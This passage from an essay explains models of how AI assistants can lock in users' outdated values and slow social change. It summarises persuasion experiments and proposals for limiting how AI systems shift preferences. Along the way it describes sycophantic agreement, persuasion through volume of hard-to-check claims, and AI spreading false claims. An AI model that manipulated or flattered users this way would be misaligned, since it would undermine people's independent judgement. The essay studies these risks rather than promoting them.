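Suppose workshops keep opening in the village, so that E moves by one unit per step. Let w be 0.05 and λ be 0.1. If the assistant has no influence, a woman's values settle 20 units behind E, because experience then moves her by 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit per step, just enough to keep up. If α is 0.1, the calculation changes:

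1. The assistant's model trails her by 10 units, because it closes a tenth of the gap at each step while she moves one unit.
2. The model pulls her back by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit per step.
3. Experience now has to move her by 2 units per step, one to cancel this pull and one to keep up with E.
4. At a rate of 0.05, this requires a gap of 40 units.

Her values are now the ones that would have suited her 40 steps ago, compared with 20 without the assistant. In general, the lag is (α + λ)/(λw) times the speed at which E changes.

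Faster updating reduces her lag because a more recent model pulls her back less. If λ rose to 0.5, the model would trail her by 2 units and pull her back by 0.2 units per step, so her lag would fall to 24. It can't fall below 20, which is her lag without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that very rapid adjustment might cause unwanted swings in practice.

In these two equations, lock-in only delays the user's move toward E. Once E stops changing, the assistant's model comes to match the user, its pull on her disappears, and she eventually reaches E. If one sudden change moves E away from both the user and the model, she closes nine-tenths of the gap in about 46 steps without the assistant's influence and about 98 with it. Stronger influence can make the delay very long; with α at 0.5, she needs about 287 steps.

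A user may not notice that her values no longer suit her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when its model of their values is accurate, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. A user's values and her assistant's model of them can therefore both become outdated while she continues to trust the assistant.

The delay has wider effects if institutions wait for people's values to change, as a council might wait for public opinion before changing a law. Tomašev and colleagues represent this by letting E move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. Outside forces such as new technology still push E forward, but its speed is now their speed divided by:

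1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)

With κ at 0.05 and the other numbers as before, E changes at half the speed of the outside forces if the assistants have no influence, and at a third of their speed if α is 0.1. This is close to the old objection about social welfare, because the assistants learn values that people formed under earlier conditions and then slow change in both the people and their institutions.

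The two models have opposite implications for an assistant that always agrees with its user. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, a perfectly accurate assistant has no influence on the user's values, because M and V are equal. In Qiu and colleagues' model, such agreement can cause lock-in, because the user mistakes her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent support. Tomašev and colleagues' model includes flattery, but only as something that makes people less likely to stop using an assistant that has fallen behind.

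Tomašev and colleagues also count a person as doing well when her values fit her circumstances. Under S, a village woman who stops wanting a job fits her circumstances better than one who still wants it. In their model, her sour grapes would be a success, and an assistant that kept reminding her of her old ambition would be a hindrance. They acknowledge this problem and note that attachment to past values may protect people from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. If a village under R introduced the bar on women's work, assistants that held women to their earlier values might help them resist it.

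One model measures how far beliefs are from the truth about some fact, and the other measures how far values are from what suits present conditions, so neither measures justice.

### Whether AI systems change people's opinions

How much these loops matter depends on how much AI systems influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with a language model that favoured one side. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

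*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed attitudes by 6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. Coaching the debaters reduced the difference to about 4 points.

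The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. With those limits, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

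In one experiment, the AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later (median ten). Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

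A single conversation is therefore unlikely to lock in anyone's values. People who consult an assistant every day might be influenced again before the last effect has faded, but these experiments did not test years of daily use. They also differed from ordinary use because the researchers told the AI to persuade people, who had agreed to take part and typically talked to it for 14 minutes. Jakesch's experiment is closer to everyday use because participants encountered the model's opinions while it helped them write.

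AI persuasion can support the existing order or oppose it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it could strengthen governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns, which can afford the best systems. Even if both sides of a dispute had the same system, its developer could decide which positions it argues for. But if persuasive AI became cheap and widely available, small charities and grassroots activists could compete with richer opponents.

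In the village, R wins if a campaign raises the women's average answer above 1.33 or reduces the men's objection below 1.5. The women have little money under S, so cheap AI would benefit them, while expensive AI would give the elders the advantage. The elders could also use AI to spread the false claim that children suffer when their mothers work, which might be as persuasive as the truth.

An AI system could also weaken the existing social order without arguing for anything. If it told the village's men what the other men privately thought about women working, they might act differently, just as the researchers' figures changed the behaviour of some Saudi husbands.

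### Governing how preferences change

If an AI system can change what people want, their satisfaction is weaker evidence that it serves them well. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Galbraith made a similar complaint about advertisers. Systems can also influence people without being designed to persuade them. Before the 2018 American elections, researchers randomly chose some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. They consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

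*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses that experiment, among other evidence, to argue that developers should govern how their systems change preferences. Its framework treats preferences and beliefs as part of the situation that an AI system's actions alter. The system would still try to improve people's lives, but only in ways that meet five constraints, each of which raises a difficulty in the village.

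| Constraint | What it requires | Difficulty in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values | A woman who starts to want a job may feel torn, and the system could end the conflict by talking her out of it |
| Reflective endorsement | The person should approve, at the end, of how her life has gone | A woman may come to approve of life under whichever order she ends up in |
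| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast the system changes preferences, compared with a baseline | Someone has to choose the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Do not make people's factual errors worse | This covers claims about children's health, but not the moral dispute over the bar |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want | S has already closed many of the women's options |

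The third constraint limits a feedback loop most directly. For each period, a developer would estimate the distance between a person's preferences with the AI system and the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The developer would then add up these distances and keep the total within a budget. Suppose the budget is 3 points, and the AI raises a village woman's answer by 0.4 in the first year, after which it stays 0.4 above the baseline. Each year adds 0.4 to the total, which reaches 3.2 in the eighth year and exceeds the budget. If the change had lasted only one year, it would have used 0.4 of the budget. The rule therefore restricts lasting changes most, the kind that could replace S.

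Developers could instead require every change to be an improvement by both a person's old preferences and her new ones. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. If it were applied to the village's totals, it would keep whichever order was already in place, because each order scores best among people who grew up under it.

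Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints do not determine which changes are improvements, and that developers need a moral standard to decide this. Ruan suggests judging systems by how far they increase people's lasting capability to flourish. A developer using this standard would have to decide whether women flourish at home, which the village disputes.

Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem when they propose that an assistant should reduce its influence whenever its user's values are far from E. The assistant would need a way to estimate which values suit the user's circumstances. If its developer based that estimate on the village's existing rules, the assistant would reduce its influence while a woman learned to accept the bar.

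Choosing a baseline for bounded influence requires a similar judgement. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is useful for limiting manipulation, but inadequate when existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination. With that baseline, nothing that girls learn at school under S would count towards the limit, while an assistant that told them about jobs would soon reach it. A developer could choose a different baseline, such as a school that taught girls about life under both orders, but would first have to decide that this upbringing was fairer than their current one.
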